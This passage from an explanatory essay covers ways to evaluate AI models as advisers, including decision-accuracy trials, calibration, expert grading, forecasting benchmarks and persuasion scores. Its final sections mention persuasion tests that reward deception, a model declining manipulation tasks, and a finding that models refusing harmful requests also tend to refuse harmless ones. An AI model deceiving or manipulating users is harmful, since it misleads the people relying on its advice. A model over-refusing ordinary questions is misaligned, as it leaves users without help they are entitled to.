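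The change in how accurately people decide, compared with a control group, is the closest measure of usefulness. A buyer could measure it for two advisers without testing dozens of models. If people's scores vary by 20 percentage points, as in the example above, detecting a 10-point difference between advisers takes about 63 people with each, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 250. The result applies mainly to people like those in the test. In Merali's translation experiment, for example, the gains from better models were four times as large for less skilled translators. The measure also counts trivial and disastrous mistakes equally unless the researchers weight them.

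Calibration is how well stated confidence matches results. A calibrated adviser who is 70% sure of each of 100 answers gets about 70 right. Calibration would help users decide when to get a second opinion, though a persuasion test doesn't reward it. But an adviser can be perfectly calibrated and useless, for example by giving each option a 50% chance on every two-option question. A test should also measure the user's confidence. In the medical licensing experiment, participants became more confident in 35.9% of cases and less confident in 5.1%, although they got 42.5% of their final answers wrong.

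Experts can also grade the advice directly. Help Net Security's *LLM security advice looks solid until you check the hard cases* (2026) describes HelpBench, in which 18 models answered 450 questions about digital safety. They scored about 82% against experts' checklists, but about one answer in ten scored below 65%. Most models explained how to remove spyware from a phone without warning that its sudden removal could alert an abuser and lead to violence. A persuasion test would probably miss that omission. Expert grades don't show what people do with the advice, though, and few people would follow some of the recommendations, such as throwing away an infected device.

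### Forecasting as a test of advice

Forecasting contests score answers against what later happens, so a wrong answer gets no extra credit for being convincing. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* presents FutureEval, which tests AI systems on future events in areas such as health, technology and geopolitics. ForecastBench, which the research group Epoch AI tracks, does the same with questions from prediction markets and public databases. Its scoring builds on the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Because new questions keep arriving, a model can't have learned the answers in training.

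These forecasting contests measure judgement under uncertainty, which much advice requires. They don't test whether a model asks about someone's circumstances or explains itself clearly. They also can't score a forecast about the option someone turned down, such as staying in an old job.

A model that forecasts well may also fail to help its users forecast well. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, had people forecast real events with or without one of four models. On a Brier scale multiplied by 100, where lower is better, the models alone averaged 5.5 and people alone averaged 14.7. People with a model averaged about 13.6, so they lost most of the model's advantage. The nine who used the model to confirm a guess they had already made scored 31.7, worse than the 25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Another nine,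 who questioned the model and reasoned with it, scored 3.8.

This was a small pilot, and Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, based on how they had worked. The paper also gives only weak support for its title's claim that benchmarks don't predict results. It shows that people's own reasoning scores didn't predict how well they forecast with AI, but it doesn't report how people did with each of the four models.

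### Reading a high, low or refused score

A high persuasion or debate score shows that a model argues well under that test's conditions. If the test used reasoned argument and compared models of very different strengths, the winner is probably also more capable in general, which may make its advice better. An exam in the relevant subject would measure that capability more directly. Persuasion tests rank the leading models differently, so a high score gives a buyer almost no reason to choose one of them over another. It does give an evaluator a reason to check accuracy more carefully, because users are more likely to act on a persuasive model's mistakes. If the test rewarded deception, a high score is also a reason to worry that the model could mislead users.

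A low score is harder to interpret. The model may be weak, in which case it will usually do badly on knowledge tests too. But it may also have written short answers, expressed uncertainty or corrected the claim it was supposed to defend, and none of these makes it a worse adviser. A buyer should ask what the instructions were and how many attempts the model declined. People may still ignore good advice from an unconvincing model, so someone choosing a system to help patients take their medicine, for example, should test whether patients take it.

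When a model refuses a task, its score doesn't measure how well it could argue. In the nine-method comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational tests, but among the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation tests. It declined most of the attempts in each of those three, so its low scores are not evidence that it couldn't manipulate people.

A model's refusal to con someone out of money is a good sign about its safeguards, but it is little evidence that the model knows anything about pensions. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too, so a buyer should check that the model will answer the ordinary questions its users are likely to ask.
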